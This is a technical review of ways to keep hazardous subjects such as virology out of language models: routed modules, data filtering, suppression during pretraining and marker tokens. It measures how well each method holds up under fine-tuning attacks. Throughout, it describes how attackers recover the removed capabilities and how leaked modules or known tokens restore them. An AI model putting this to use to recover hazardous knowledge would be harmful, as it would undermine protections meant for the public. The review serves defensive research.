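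Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a plain-language account of the work, describes the simplest case, in which the shared weights never learn from sensitive text. Letting them learn from some of it improves the model but weakens the isolation. Roland and colleagues measured this trade-off with a compute ratio, which is 1 minus the compute penalty from the SGTM results. A ratio of 0.9 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as the unfiltered baseline did after 90% of its training.

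In a small model trained on children's stories, freezing the shared weights on every sensitive batch gave a ratio of 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics. Never freezing them gave 0.97 and 0.89. A fine-tuning attack raised the ratio on removed topics to 0.78 with freezing and to 0.97 without it, so hardly any protection was left without freezing.

Random modules run in general batches because the parts of a network adapt to each other, as Ghosal and colleagues had found with strict routing. When modules never ran on general stories, switching one on lowered the general ratio from 0.98 to 0.87. When a module ran on every general story, the shared weights came to depend on it, and deleting all the modules lowered the ratio to 0.79.

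### Children's stories

The first full comparison used two million synthetic stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million parameters. Four topics each had a module: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. Roland and colleagues ran one GRAM model in five settings, with all modules off or just one on, and compared it with five separately filtered models.

The two methods gave similar results on each topic. With every module off, GRAM had ratios of 0.61 on deadlines, 0.69 on aliens, 0.90 on bygone eras and 0.85 on cultural traditions. The model trained on data with all four topics filtered out had 0.64, 0.69, 0.90 and 0.84. A model can apparently learn most of what it needs for a story about a bygone era from other stories, so neither method could remove much of that capability.

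In one story opening, a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home. The model continued the story with a small, glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

The attacker fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 stories from each removed topic. The average ratio on these topics rose from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM and from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering. For maximum entropy, the post-hoc method in the comparison, it rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

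The team also increased the number of modules from 4 to 20 while holding the total amount of sensitive text fixed. General ability stayed at about 0.88, but removal became somewhat weaker as each module had less text to learn from.

### Four real subjects

For the more realistic test, the team trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The general text included papers from other fields in the same format as the sensitive ones, so that a model couldn't get better at virology just by learning the format.

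For each missing subject, the attacker had 512 passages totaling about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of the baseline's training data on that subject. The attacker trained on them for up to 200 passes and kept the best result. The table gives compute ratios averaged over the five settings.

| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Subjects removed, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
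| Filtering | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.578 |
| GRAM | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| Branching with adapters | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 0.560 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.887 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.906 |

Maximum entropy removed the most before the attack, but the least of that removal remained afterwards. This is strong evidence against maximum entropy, but the comparison doesn't include a post-hoc method designed to resist relearning, such as MLP breaking combined with CIR.

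Roland and colleagues describe GRAM as about as resistant as filtering. That is roughly right, but the attack raised GRAM's ratio by 0.087 and filtering's by 0.048, and the 90% confidence intervals for the final ratios do not overlap. The most likely reason is that GRAM's shared weights learned from half of the sensitive text, and some of that knowledge remained after the deletion. Branching fits this explanation, since its base model never saw the sensitive text and branching recovered no more than filtering did. Repeating the run with the shared weights frozen during all training on sensitive text would test this explanation.

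The attack used a fixed amount of text, so it does not show how much an attacker would need to restore the removed capabilities. It also used the same learning rate for every model, a quarter of the peak rate in pretraining, and a different rate might have restored more. Still, the attack left the filtered models well short of the baseline, whereas Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models matched their baseline on medical papers after training on less than half as much text. The experiments differ in many ways, but one reason for the gap may be that Roland and colleagues' models had already learned the format of scientific papers.

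The ratios behind these averages also differ widely between subjects. With only the virology module on, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. Branching gave similar figures, so the subject seems to matter more than the method. Much of the information that helps a model predict a cybersecurity paper is evidently also in general text and other computer science, so a developer who removes only the labelled papers doesn't remove it.

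### Larger models

The team then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion. This table gives the ratios for filtering and then GRAM, with virology kept and the other three subjects removed.

| Parameters | General text | Subjects removed | Subjects removed, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.927 / 0.921 | 0.665 / 0.704 | 1.051 / 1.089 |
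| 200 million | 0.912 / 0.900 | 0.540 / 0.567 | 0.787 / 0.843 |
| 800 million | 0.991 / 0.960 | 0.491 / 0.494 | 0.579 / 0.613 |
| 2 billion | 0.969 / 0.943 | 0.427 / 0.434 | 0.474 / 0.502 |
| 5 billion | 0.977 / 0.957 | 0.419 / 0.420 | 0.449 / 0.448 |

Isolation improves with model size for both methods, although most of the gain comes before 2 billion parameters. The smallest models had no protection, since they outperformed the baseline after the attack. The fixed attack budget accounts for part of the trend, because it was about 22% of the 50-million-parameter baseline's training data on each subject but only 0.2% of the largest baseline's. An attacker would need about 54 million tokens per subject to match the 22% share at 5 billion parameters. Anthropic says that getting around the protection took relatively more resources as models grew, but the experiment did not measure this.

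The ratios are also relative to a baseline that improves with model size. Roland and colleagues note that in absolute terms, larger models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones.

GRAM performed as well as filtering after the attack only at 5 billion parameters, where the team trained one model of each kind and changed the procedure. In the smaller models, a shortcut in how the training code combined batches had diluted the modules' updates, so the team compensated by training GRAM on the sensitive text three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters, they fixed the shortcut but kept the extra repetition, which raised the ratio on virology to 1.51.

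GRAM did slightly worse than filtering on general text at all seven model sizes, by 0.006 to 0.031. Switching on all four modules of the 800-million-parameter model, a combination it had never trained in, lowered its general ratio from 0.960 to 0.902. Branching lost more in the same test. With all four adapters attached, its general ratio fell from 0.948 to 0.761 and its virology ratio from 0.951 to 0.780, while GRAM's virology ratio was still 0.948. These results all measure text loss. The team did not test practical tasks or check whether the separation survives the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

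### Missing labels

GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared in models with 400 million parameters when the team hid half of the labels. Filtering and branching treated the unlabelled text as general. GRAM kept all the modules active on this text and trained them along with the shared weights. Absorption should then concentrate most of the knowledge of each subject in the right module, even though the procedure doesn't explicitly direct it there.

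| Method | Subjects removed | Subjects removed, after attack |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.600 | 0.760 |
| Filtering | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| Branching with adapters | 0.854 | 0.857 |

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption but did not try to reverse it, so the second column is an important addition. GRAM was 0.251 below filtering before the attack and 0.091 below it afterwards. Fine-tuning on a small sample removed nearly two-thirds of the advantage, which suggests that the shared weights had learned a good deal from the unlabelled text and that deleting the modules had partly hidden it. GRAM still did better than filtering with the same labels. As in Rathi and Radford's test of labelling errors, the gaps in the labels were random, unlike a real classifier's mistakes.

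### Who holds the module

All of these attacks assume that the attacker has the model but not the deleted module. Someone who also has the module can restore the subject without fine-tuning. When Roland and colleagues gradually raised a module's multiplier from 0 to 1, the model's ability in that subject returned smoothly, reaching 0.98 for virology, and its general ability did not change.

A company that keeps its weights private can store every module and switch them on for approved customers, but anyone who steals the full set of weights gets all the subjects. A company that publishes its weights has to delete the modules first, and it can't take back one that leaks later. Modules are easy to share. At two bytes per parameter, a virology module for the 800-million-parameter model would be about 100 megabytes, and it would work in any public copy with the same shared weights. Giving a trusted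 laboratory its own copy of the weights therefore creates a risk that a module will leak from the laboratory, which the company avoids if it only gives the laboratory access to the model over the internet.

AE Studio, which led the research, reports in its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the method as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

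After deletion, the model can also still use facts in its prompt. When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues posted the work on LessWrong, a reader asked whether it would still help once models could work out missing knowledge for themselves. One reply was that a developer could monitor prompts for large amounts of virology, and that making a model read millions of tokens each time is at least costly. The monitoring would work only for closed models.

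### A password instead of a module

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) also aim to serve trusted and ordinary users from one model, but their method, Token Inoculation, leaves the knowledge where it is. They continue pretraining a finished chat model on 15,000 documents, a third of them biomedical papers. They insert a special token before each sentence that a scoring rule flags as hazardous, about 40% of the sentences in those papers. They then fine-tune the model to answer hazardous questions when its reply starts with the token and to refuse them when it doesn't.

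On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 79.2% to 17.9%. A score below the 25% expected from guessing suggests that the model is refusing to answer rather than lacking the knowledge. Accuracy on the MMLU virology questions fell only from 53.6% to 48.2%. Marking the sentences helped preserve the virology score, which ordinary refusal training roughly halved. In a separate chat-format test, the model refused 88.8% of hazardous questions even when the user typed the token into the question.

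When the provider put the token at the start of the reply, accuracy rose to 80.4%, slightly above the original model's. Someone with the weights and the token could do the same without any training. A developer could withhold the token, but the knowledge would still be in the weights, where fine-tuning could expose it.

The paper does not run a test of that kind. Its attacks only insert the token into the user's question, and the paper leaves adaptive attackers to later work. Refusal training is a discouraging precedent, because Łucki and colleagues largely undid it with ten harmless passages.

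## Suppressing a subject throughout pretraining

Filtering only withholds text on a subject, while Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, also trains the model to do badly on it. DETER removes medical documents from the pretraining data, then uses some of them at regular intervals to make the model worse at medicine. In their largest model, recovering medical ability took 20 times as much training as it did after filtering alone, and general ability suffered little. But an attacker still needed only about 50 training steps to recover it, and on medical questions a longer attack erased DETER's advantage over token filtering.

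### Training against the deleted documents

Glarou and Jaggi use a classifier to rank every document in the pretraining data by how medical it is. They delete the highest-ranked documents until they have removed 20% of all tokens. The most medical of the deleted documents, which account for 5% of all tokens, become the forget set.

The two cut-offs differ because wrongly deleting a harmless document does less damage than wrongly putting it in the forget set. The filter removes 99% of medical documents, but only 45% of the documents it deletes are medical, so some harmless text is wasted. The forget set has a stricter threshold because the model would actively train against any harmless text in it. About 94% of its documents are medical, but it includes only half of the medical documents in the data.

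Pretraining then runs on the filtered text as usual, with one suppression step after every 50 ordinary steps. That step uses gradient ascent on the forget set. With the simplest optimiser, it would be

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta_t\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate of ordinary pretraining at step $t$, and $c$ is the suppression strength. With $c = 5$, a suppression step uses five times the ordinary learning rate. The developer also chooses a start time, the point in pretraining at which suppression begins. In the main experiments it begins immediately, with $c = 5$ in the three smaller models and $c = 3$ in the largest. The largest model takes about 63,000 ordinary steps and 1,260 suppression steps, so suppression adds only about 2% to the compute.

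Practical optimisers base each update on both the current gradient and running averages of past gradients, known as the optimiser state. If ordinary and suppression steps shared a state, the push away from medicine would carry over into the next ordinary steps, and ordinary gradients would distort the suppression. DETER therefore keeps a separate state for each, which raises memory use by a third to a half.

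Keeping the states separate mainly protects neighbouring subjects. In one comparison of models with 113 million parameters, sharing the state raised the loss on biology abstracts by 25.60 over the unfiltered baseline, against 0.57 with separate states. The removed capability was almost equally hard to recover in both cases. Sharing also made the model appear much worse at medicine on release, but nearly all of that extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of the attack.

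### How much slower recovery becomes

The attacker fine-tunes each model on PubMed articles until its loss on other PubMed articles matches the unfiltered baseline's. At 1.03 billion parameters, this took 0.10 million tokens after document filtering, 0.15 million after document filtering and RMU, 0.23 million after token filtering, and 2.09 million with DETER. The table shows how the fine-tuning needed to match the baseline changes with model size under DETER. The percentages are based on 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, the amount that Glarou and Jaggi used.

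| Parameters | DETER, tokens to recovery | Multiple of filtering alone | DETER, share of pretraining tokens | Filtering alone, share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 | 0.017% | 0.006% |
| 224 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 | 0.010% | 0.003% |
| 521 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 | 0.015% | 0.001% |
| 1.03 billion | 2.09 million | 20.4 | 0.010% | 0.0005% |

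The multiple rose partly because filtering got weaker. The retraining needed to recover the subject after DETER grew about fivefold while the pretraining data grew ninefold, so it fell by about 40% as a share of pretraining. For filtering, that share fell by more than 90%. The multiple of 20 is also imprecise, because the largest filtered model recovered after an average of about two and a half attack steps. One more step would have cut the multiple to about 15.

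Every recovery in this experiment took very little text. For DETER, it took 2.09 million tokens, which is about 51 attack steps, or the text of a few hundred research papers. O'Brien and colleagues attacked the Deep Ignorance models with nearly 150 times as much text, although those models were larger and the subject was different.

As with filtering, reaching the baseline's PubMed loss did not fully restore the model's answers to medical questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's 521-million-parameter DETER model, the loss on correct answers was 5.33 above the baseline's before the attack and 2.32 above it when the PubMed losses matched. The token-filtered model was 2.34 above the baseline at its own matching point, after about a ninth as much fine-tuning. The attacker therefore got no better answers from DETER despite the extra fine-tuning, most of which went into bringing it to the token-filtered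 model's starting point.

The team continued the attack on the two largest models, to 8 million and 16 million tokens. DETER kept a higher loss than document filtering throughout, on both PubMed and the medical questions. But on the questions, the losses for DETER and token filtering had converged by the end, and did so earlier in the larger model. An attacker who wants a model that can answer medical questions, and who trains for long enough, would therefore gain little if the developer had used token filtering instead of DETER. Nobody has yet tested adding suppression to token filtering, which might keep more of both advantages.

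### Unlearning a subject the model has barely learned

Glarou and Jaggi applied the unlearning method RMU to models trained on filtered documents. This increased the effort needed to recover the removed capability by less than 50% compared with filtering alone, although RMU had as many medical tokens available as DETER.

At 1.03 billion parameters, DETER took nearly 14 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, but tests at release would have made RMU look slightly more effective. The loss on medical answers was 4.69 above the baseline after RMU and 4.09 above it with DETER.

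*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* found a similar weakness when it applied unlearning methods to a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that had never been trained on the facts in question, which concerned 20 invented authors. The defender knew four facts about each author, and the attacker trained the model on eight others. This training raised a score for how much of the attacker's answers the model could reproduce from 0.032 to 0.257 in the model treated with RMU, and from 0.112 to 0.326 in the one treated with NPO. Unlearning lowered the final scores somewhat but didn't prevent the model from learning the facts.

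In a more revealing control, Glarou and Jaggi applied DETER's training signal after pretraining. They ran gradient ascent on the filtered 521-million-parameter model using the same medical documents, with a penalty for changing its predictions on other text. This increased the training needed to recover the removed capability by only about 5% over filtering alone, while DETER increased it more than thirteenfold. The two methods raised loss on general text by similar amounts, but gradient ascent after pretraining raised PubMed loss by only 0.47 over the baseline, compared with 11.10 for DETER.

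This is probably because gradient ascent harms the whole model when no ordinary training offsets it. Xu and colleagues found that a high learning rate made forgetting permanent but also destroyed the rest of the model. In DETER, 50 ordinary training steps follow each suppression step and repair the damage to other subjects, so the developer can suppress medicine much more strongly overall. This comparison is the experiment's best evidence that suppression works better during pretraining than after it, but it covers only one model size, and the two procedures differ in more than timing.

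### The cost to biology and general ability

DETER raises the loss on ordinary web text by only 0.01 to 0.04 over the unfiltered baseline. Biology is affected more because it overlaps with medicine. The table shows the increase in loss on correct answers to biology questions.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering + RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
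| 224 million | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 521 million | 0.40 | 0.72 | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.44 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 0.59 |

An increase of 0.59 means the model typically gives each token of the right answer a little over half the baseline's probability. For medical answers, the largest DETER model gives each token about one-sixtieth of the baseline's probability. DETER has the worst effect on biology in the smallest model, but a milder effect than token filtering in the largest. The comparison at the largest size somewhat favors DETER, because the team lowered the suppression strength and made the token filter stricter at that size.

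Increasing the suppression strength $c$ at first makes the subject harder to recover, with little increase in loss on general text. As $c$ rises further, the difficulty of recovery levels off while general text loss increases faster. Larger models reach a higher difficulty of recovery before this levelling off.

Without filtering, suppression still made medical knowledge harder to recover in the 113-million-parameter model, but combining the two gave a much better tradeoff between resistance to recovery and general loss. When the data is unfiltered, ordinary training steps teach medicine while suppression steps work against that learning. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that a larger model might have enough capacity to satisfy both objectives, keeping the medical knowledge despite the suppression.

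### When to start

Glarou and Jaggi tried delaying suppression until 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. They took suppression steps more often to keep the total the same, and adjusted $c$ to keep loss on general text about level. In each cell below, the first number is the effort needed for recovery, as a multiple of the effort needed after filtering alone, and the second is the increase in loss on biology answers.

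| Parameters | Start at 0% | Start at 20% | Start at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.05 / 1.01 | 3.01 / 0.90 | 3.67 / 1.18 |
| 224 million | 4.07 / 0.73 | 6.11 / 0.72 | 6.78 / 0.96 |
| 521 million | 13.53 / 0.70 | – | 16.01 / 1.02 |

Starting at 60% gave the most resistance at every size, but it also damaged biology the most, and the difference in damage grew with size. At 521 million parameters, starting immediately kept about 85% of the resistance with much less damage. More frequent suppression doesn't explain the benefit of a late start. When the team used the 60% schedule's shorter interval from the beginning of pretraining in the smallest model, the multiple was only 2.77.

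To explain the results at larger sizes, they propose that a network early in training has not yet separated medicine from other subjects, so suppressing medicine damages features that many subjects share. Larger models may develop separate representations sooner, which would make early suppression more selective. They didn't examine the representations to check this.

DETER filters from the first step, so a late start delays only the suppression. This explains the apparent conflict with Rathi and Radford, who found that delaying loss masking made it about ten times less effective. A model whose filtering starts late spends the first part of its training learning medicine. Suppression must still come too late at some point, because gradient ascent on the finished model achieved almost nothing. Runs that start suppression at 80%, 90% and 95% of training would help locate that point.

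Other work on timing concerns behaviour rather than knowledge. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful web text to explain the danger, added examples of refusals and, in some runs, marked harmful passages with a special tag. These interventions began at the start of training or after 20% or 60% of it, and the models saw only safe text until then. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout.

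With ordinary text generation, the models that received the interventions after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest before fine-tuning, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on harmless maths problems, starting at about 20% worked best. When a search procedure discarded continuations that the model predicted would lead to the harmful tag, starting immediately worked best instead, probably because the model had had longer to learn what the tag meant. Early starts also made it easier for a simple classifier to separate safe from harmful text using the model's activations.

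Glarou and Jaggi summarise the study by Sam and colleagues as showing that starting the intervention earlier is generally better, but the results are more mixed. A later start also meant less intervention data, although safety didn't simply rise with the amount. The study provides little evidence about how hard removed capabilities are to recover, because it measured whether models produced harmful text after harmless fine-tuning, not how fast an attacker could teach them missing facts.

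There is also evidence that knowledge is harder to remove when a model is exposed to it early. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, mixed some text about music into pretraining, trained the model on music until it stopped improving, then fine-tuned it on chemistry. The early exposure made almost no difference to the music loss before the chemistry training, but models with more early exposure forgot less about music afterwards. The aim was to protect wanted abilities, but if unwanted knowledge behaves the same way, this is another reason to filter from the beginning, since whatever the model learns early may be harder to suppress later.

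### Other ways to suppress

Gradient ascent is a crude objective because it only tells the model which tokens to make less likely. Glarou and Jaggi compared it with six alternatives at 113 million parameters:

- gradient ascent that stops once a token is no more likely than a random guess;
- flattening the model's 5,000 highest-scoring options at each position;
- spreading the probability evenly over all tokens;
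- lowering only the correct token to the level of a random guess;
- imitating an early checkpoint of the same model;
- imitating a much smaller model trained on filtered text.

Plain gradient ascent gave the best balance between making the medical capability hard to recover and keeping general loss low. This advantage seemed to persist in repeat runs of the best alternatives at 224 million parameters. The paper suggests that specifying a replacement for medical predictions only adds constraints, because ordinary pretraining already supplies good predictions for other text.

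The effect of imitation depends on the teacher. Copying the network's random starting state raised the effort needed to recover the capability by 4% over filtering, while copying a checkpoint from 5% of the way through pretraining raised it by 42%. The checkpoint has already learned which words are common and which tend to follow one another, so its predictions are poor on medicine but not absurd.

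Suppressing only the medical tokens in each document concentrated the damage on medicine, but it slowed recovery less than suppressing whole documents did. The two token-level versions needed 2.43 and 2.94 times as many tokens to recover as filtering alone, compared with 3.05 times for whole documents. Errors in the token labels may explain some of this difference.

### Missing knowledge or weights that are hard to train

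The DETER model and the filtered model trained on the same filtered text, so DETER's extra resistance can't come from filtering out more text. By the measure Rosati and colleagues use for filtering, the DETER model may even contain more information about the deleted documents, because its suppression steps used some of them. Its removed capability still took longer to recover, which fits their argument that information alone does not determine the speed of recovery.

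Suppression may have erased medical knowledge that the model gained from documents the filter missed. Its effect extended beyond the forget set, since it also raised the loss on PubMed articles and exam questions. Alternatively, suppression may have left the weights in a state from which the model learns medicine slowly, regardless of how much it already knows.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, analyse how such a state could arise. Let $L^*$ be the lowest loss an attacker could reach, and let $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest curvatures of the loss surface. In an idealised bowl-shaped surface, the size of the gradient is bounded on both sides:

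$$2\sigma_{\min}(L - L^*) \;\le\; \lVert \nabla L \rVert^2 \;\le\; 2\sigma_{\max}(L - L^*)$$

Suppose the loss is 8 above its minimum, with curvatures of 0.001 and 10. The gradient's length could then be anywhere from about 0.13 to 12.6. Near the lower end, the model is on a high plateau, where each step of plain gradient descent reduces the loss only slightly. Nguyen and colleagues argue that uneven curvature is not enough to slow an attack if the gradient stays large, so a defence should also create a plateau.

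A simple plateau probably doesn't explain DETER's resistance to recovery. The attacker used Muon, an optimiser that makes the size of each update to the main weight matrices almost independent of gradient size, so a uniformly small gradient wouldn't slow the attack much. The best learning rates found were also nearly the same for DETER as for filtering, and higher rates did worse.

Blocked gradients are a more plausible cause. The neurons in these models output zero for any negative input, and no gradient passes through them when they do. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* deliberately uses a similar effect, pushing the neurons that respond most to a forbidden subject into the range where they pass little or no gradient. In a test of the principle, cutting off updates through the most responsive 10% of neurons in each layer reduced the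 attacker's gains by 24%. Repeated gradient ascent could have disabled medical neurons in the same way, but Glarou and Jaggi didn't check for this.

The results on medical questions suggest that both explanations are partly right. At 521 million parameters, fine-tuning had reversed more than half of DETER's damage to the answers by the time the model's PubMed loss matched the baseline's. The remaining damage was about the same as in the token-filtered model, which had never gone through suppression. One would expect this if DETER left the same kind of knowledge gap as filtering and added an obstacle that fine-tuning could slowly remove.

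Three tests that need little compute would help settle the matter. Counting the neurons that stay inactive on medical text would show whether suppression had blocked them. Fine-tuning the DETER and filtered models on an unrelated subject, such as law, would show whether DETER slows learning in general. In the third test, an attacker could rescale the weights, as Rosati and colleagues did with the Deep Ignorance models, or train briefly on general text to reactivate parts of the network, before training on medical text.

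Even if DETER's effect holds up in such tests, it may not carry over to hazardous subjects. Medicine is common enough that the forget set could make up 5% of the corpus, whereas a narrow subject such as weapons virology might supply only a few thousand documents. With so few documents, the model would see each one many times during suppression and might learn to fail on those texts without losing the wider subject. The largest model in the experiment has about 1 billion parameters, and the team pretrained each model only once, so the trend with size and the exact multiples are both uncertain.

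## Separating subjects first and unlearning afterwards

Filtering and suppression leave a developer with no model that knows the unwanted subject, even for trusted users. A developer can instead let the model learn everything, train it to keep the subject separate from the rest, and remove the subject later with an ordinary unlearning method. There is fairly good evidence that this reduces the damage to the rest of the model, but very little on whether it makes the subject harder to relearn. The clearest experiments don't include a relearning attack, and the one early test that does also deleted part of the network, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the separation.

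### Routing, deletion and then RMU

Showing that shaping a model helps a later unlearning step can take four models: an ordinary one, a shaped one, and a copy of each after unlearning. Write $C_{su}$ for the recovery cost, where $s$ is 1 if the developer shaped the model and $u$ is 1 if the developer then applied unlearning. Shaping makes the unlearning hold better if

$$C_{11} - C_{10} > C_{01} - C_{00}$$

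$C_{00}$ is zero because there is nothing to recover in an ordinary model that still contains the subject knowledge. If shaping removes no knowledge, $C_{10}$ is zero too, and the test is whether $C_{11}$ exceeds $C_{01}$. But if shaping also removes some of the subject, $C_{11}$ can exceed both $C_{10}$ and $C_{01}$ just because the attacker has two things to undo. Suppose restoring the subject takes 10 million tokens in a shaped model with some weights deleted, and 4 million in an ordinary model after RMU. If it took 14 million with shaping, deletion and RMU combined, that would be the highest of the three. But RMU would have added only 4 million, the same as it adds to an ordinary model.

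The test in *Gradient Routing* has this problem. The paper applied RMU to its 28-million-parameter story model only after deleting the neurons reserved for stories about trees and repairing the damage. RMU ran for 500 steps on batches of 80 stories. It changed one matrix in each of the first six layers, pushed the activations on forget stories towards a random vector of length 100, and weighted the retain term 200 times as heavily as the forget term.

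The combination resisted recovery better than either method alone. After fine-tuning on 64 forget stories, less than 0.1% of those in the training data, the model's loss on other forget stories stayed further above its level before any unlearning. The team tested the combination only with every forget story labelled, and the paper plots the result as a single point without stating its value.

Since the deletion came before RMU, this may just be the combined effect of two separate obstacles. Similar combinations have added little. Circuit breaking barely slowed fine-tuning of the filtered Deep Ignorance models, and RMU raised the effort needed to recover the capability in Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models by less than half. A better control would apply RMU to an ordinary model and to the routed model with its reserved neurons still in place, then attack both.

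### Six models trained on the same text

In September 2026, Wybitul and colleagues ran most of that control, but not the attack. They trained six versions of the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model that Shilov and colleagues had used. The versions used ordinary training until the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their steps, which used SGTM to route biology into a small group of reserved weights. They did not delete the reserved weights afterwards, so each model kept whatever biology it had learned.

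The team put ordinary training before the SGTM steps, which gave them a more gradual range of separation between subjects. They expected that scattering the SGTM steps through training at random would separate the subjects strongly even with a small share of those steps, because of absorption.

To check that the models really differed, they took passages on two subjects, averaged the last layer's activations over each passage and scaled the result to length one. This turns every passage into a point, and each subject into a cloud of points. The Variance Entanglement Score, which Zhao and colleagues used in a 2024 study of what makes unlearning hard, compares the spread within the clouds with the distance between them. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, give the formula as

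$$E = \frac{\dfrac{1}{|R|}\displaystyle\sum_{i \in R}\lVert \phi_i - \mu_R \rVert^2 + \dfrac{1}{|F|}\displaystyle\sum_{j \in F}\lVert \phi_j - \mu_F \rVert^2}{\lVert \mu_R - \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert \mu_F - \mu \rVert^2}$$

Here $R$ and $F$ are the retain and forget passages, $\phi_i$ is the point for passage $i$, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_F$ are the centres of the two clouds, and $\mu$ is the centre of all the points. A lower score means less entanglement. For example, suppose there are two clouds of equal size, and the average squared distance from a point to its own cloud's centre is 0.8 in each. If the centres are 0.4 apart, each is 0.2 from the overall centre, and the score is 1.6 / 0.08 = 20. If the centres are 0.8 apart and the spread is the same, the score falls to 5.

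The size of the score depends heavily on the data. Tang and Khanna found values around 20 for questions about invented authors and below 1 for passages from novels, so comparing scores across different texts is not very informative. Wybitul and colleagues therefore report changes relative to the model with no SGTM. They also used two other measures of the distance between the clouds that take more of the clouds' shape into account.

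By all three measures, biology moved further from other subjects as the share of SGTM rose. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, which divides the six models into three that are more entangled and three that are more separated. As a check, the team compared general articles with articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM treats both kinds the same, so the distance between them should not have changed. It grew, but only a quarter to a third as much as the distance between biology and general articles. The team attributes this to unlabelled biology in the neighbouring articles, which led SGTM to partly move them too.

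The measures capture only part of entanglement, since two subjects can be far apart in the last layer and still depend on the same weights in earlier ones. SGTM also concentrates biology in 1.7% of the weights as it separates representations, and an unlearning method might benefit from the concentration even if the separation made no difference. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement.

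### Less damage to other subjects

The team applied three unlearning methods to each model, without telling the methods anything about the reserved weights. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology while lowering it on general text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WGA}} = L_{\text{retain}} - \lambda L^{w}_{\text{forget}}$$

The $w$ means each forget token's loss counts in proportion to $p^{0.1}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. A token with probability 0.5 has a weight of 0.93 and one with probability 0.001 has a weight of 0.50, so the method puts more weight on tokens the model predicts well.

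Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) comes from Siddiqui and colleagues, who had argued that moving the weights further makes unlearning harder to reverse. It trains on general text and rewards distance from the original weights $\theta_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WDR}} = L_{\text{retain}} - \lambda \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\theta|}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2}$$

The third method was RMU, aimed at the seventh layer.

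Wybitul and colleagues ran four to six settings of each method with five random seeds, then compared the models once unlearning had raised the biology loss by 0.4. At that point, a model typically gives the right token about two-thirds of its earlier probability. The table shows the damage to other subjects in the ordinary model divided by the damage in the most separated models.

| Method | General text | Medicine, chemistry and environment |
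|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 | About 4 |
| WDR | About 1.3, with overlapping errors | Same order, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 | No clear order |

The WGA result is the most convincing. The ordinary model had the most damage to retained knowledge at every level of forgetting, and the six models divided into the same two groups as in the entanglement measurements. The benefit extended to the neighbouring subjects, which had no protection because none of the methods trained on them. With RMU, one of the more entangled models did about as well as the separated ones. RMU also caused only about a hundredth as much damage to retained knowledge as WDR, so reducing it fourfold makes little practical difference.

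WDR is the only one of the three designed to resist relearning, and it gained the least from separation. One possible reason is that it never trains on biology articles. The model loses biology only because its weights drift and nothing in the training maintains that subject, so WDR has no direct way to use the separation.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the models did not start with the same knowledge of biology, which is why the team measured each one from its own starting loss. Shilov and colleagues had trained a model of the same design with SGTM throughout, and before any deletion its biology loss was no better than an ordinary model's after 15% of the training compute. The most separated model in the new experiment had probably also learned less biology. Raising its biology loss by another 0.4 may therefore damage other subjects less simply because its shared weights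 held less biology at the start. Comparing the models at the same final biology loss would help. So would using SGTM settings that let the model learn more biology, which Shilov and colleagues have already tried.

### What separation might do to relearning

Wybitul and colleagues report no relearning attack in their main experiments or appendices, and it is hard to predict how one would turn out.

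If unlearning does less damage to general ability, a developer can unlearn more aggressively for the same total damage. This may not make the removed capability harder to recover, since Deeb and Roger found that strengthening RMU hardly reduced what an attacker recovered. *Distance Is Not Enough* gives a better reason for optimism. By its account, a model that keeps its subjects apart should have more weights that fine-tuning on retain text can't easily repair. The unlearning might then survive fine-tuning by an ordinary customer, or by an attacker who has only harmless text.

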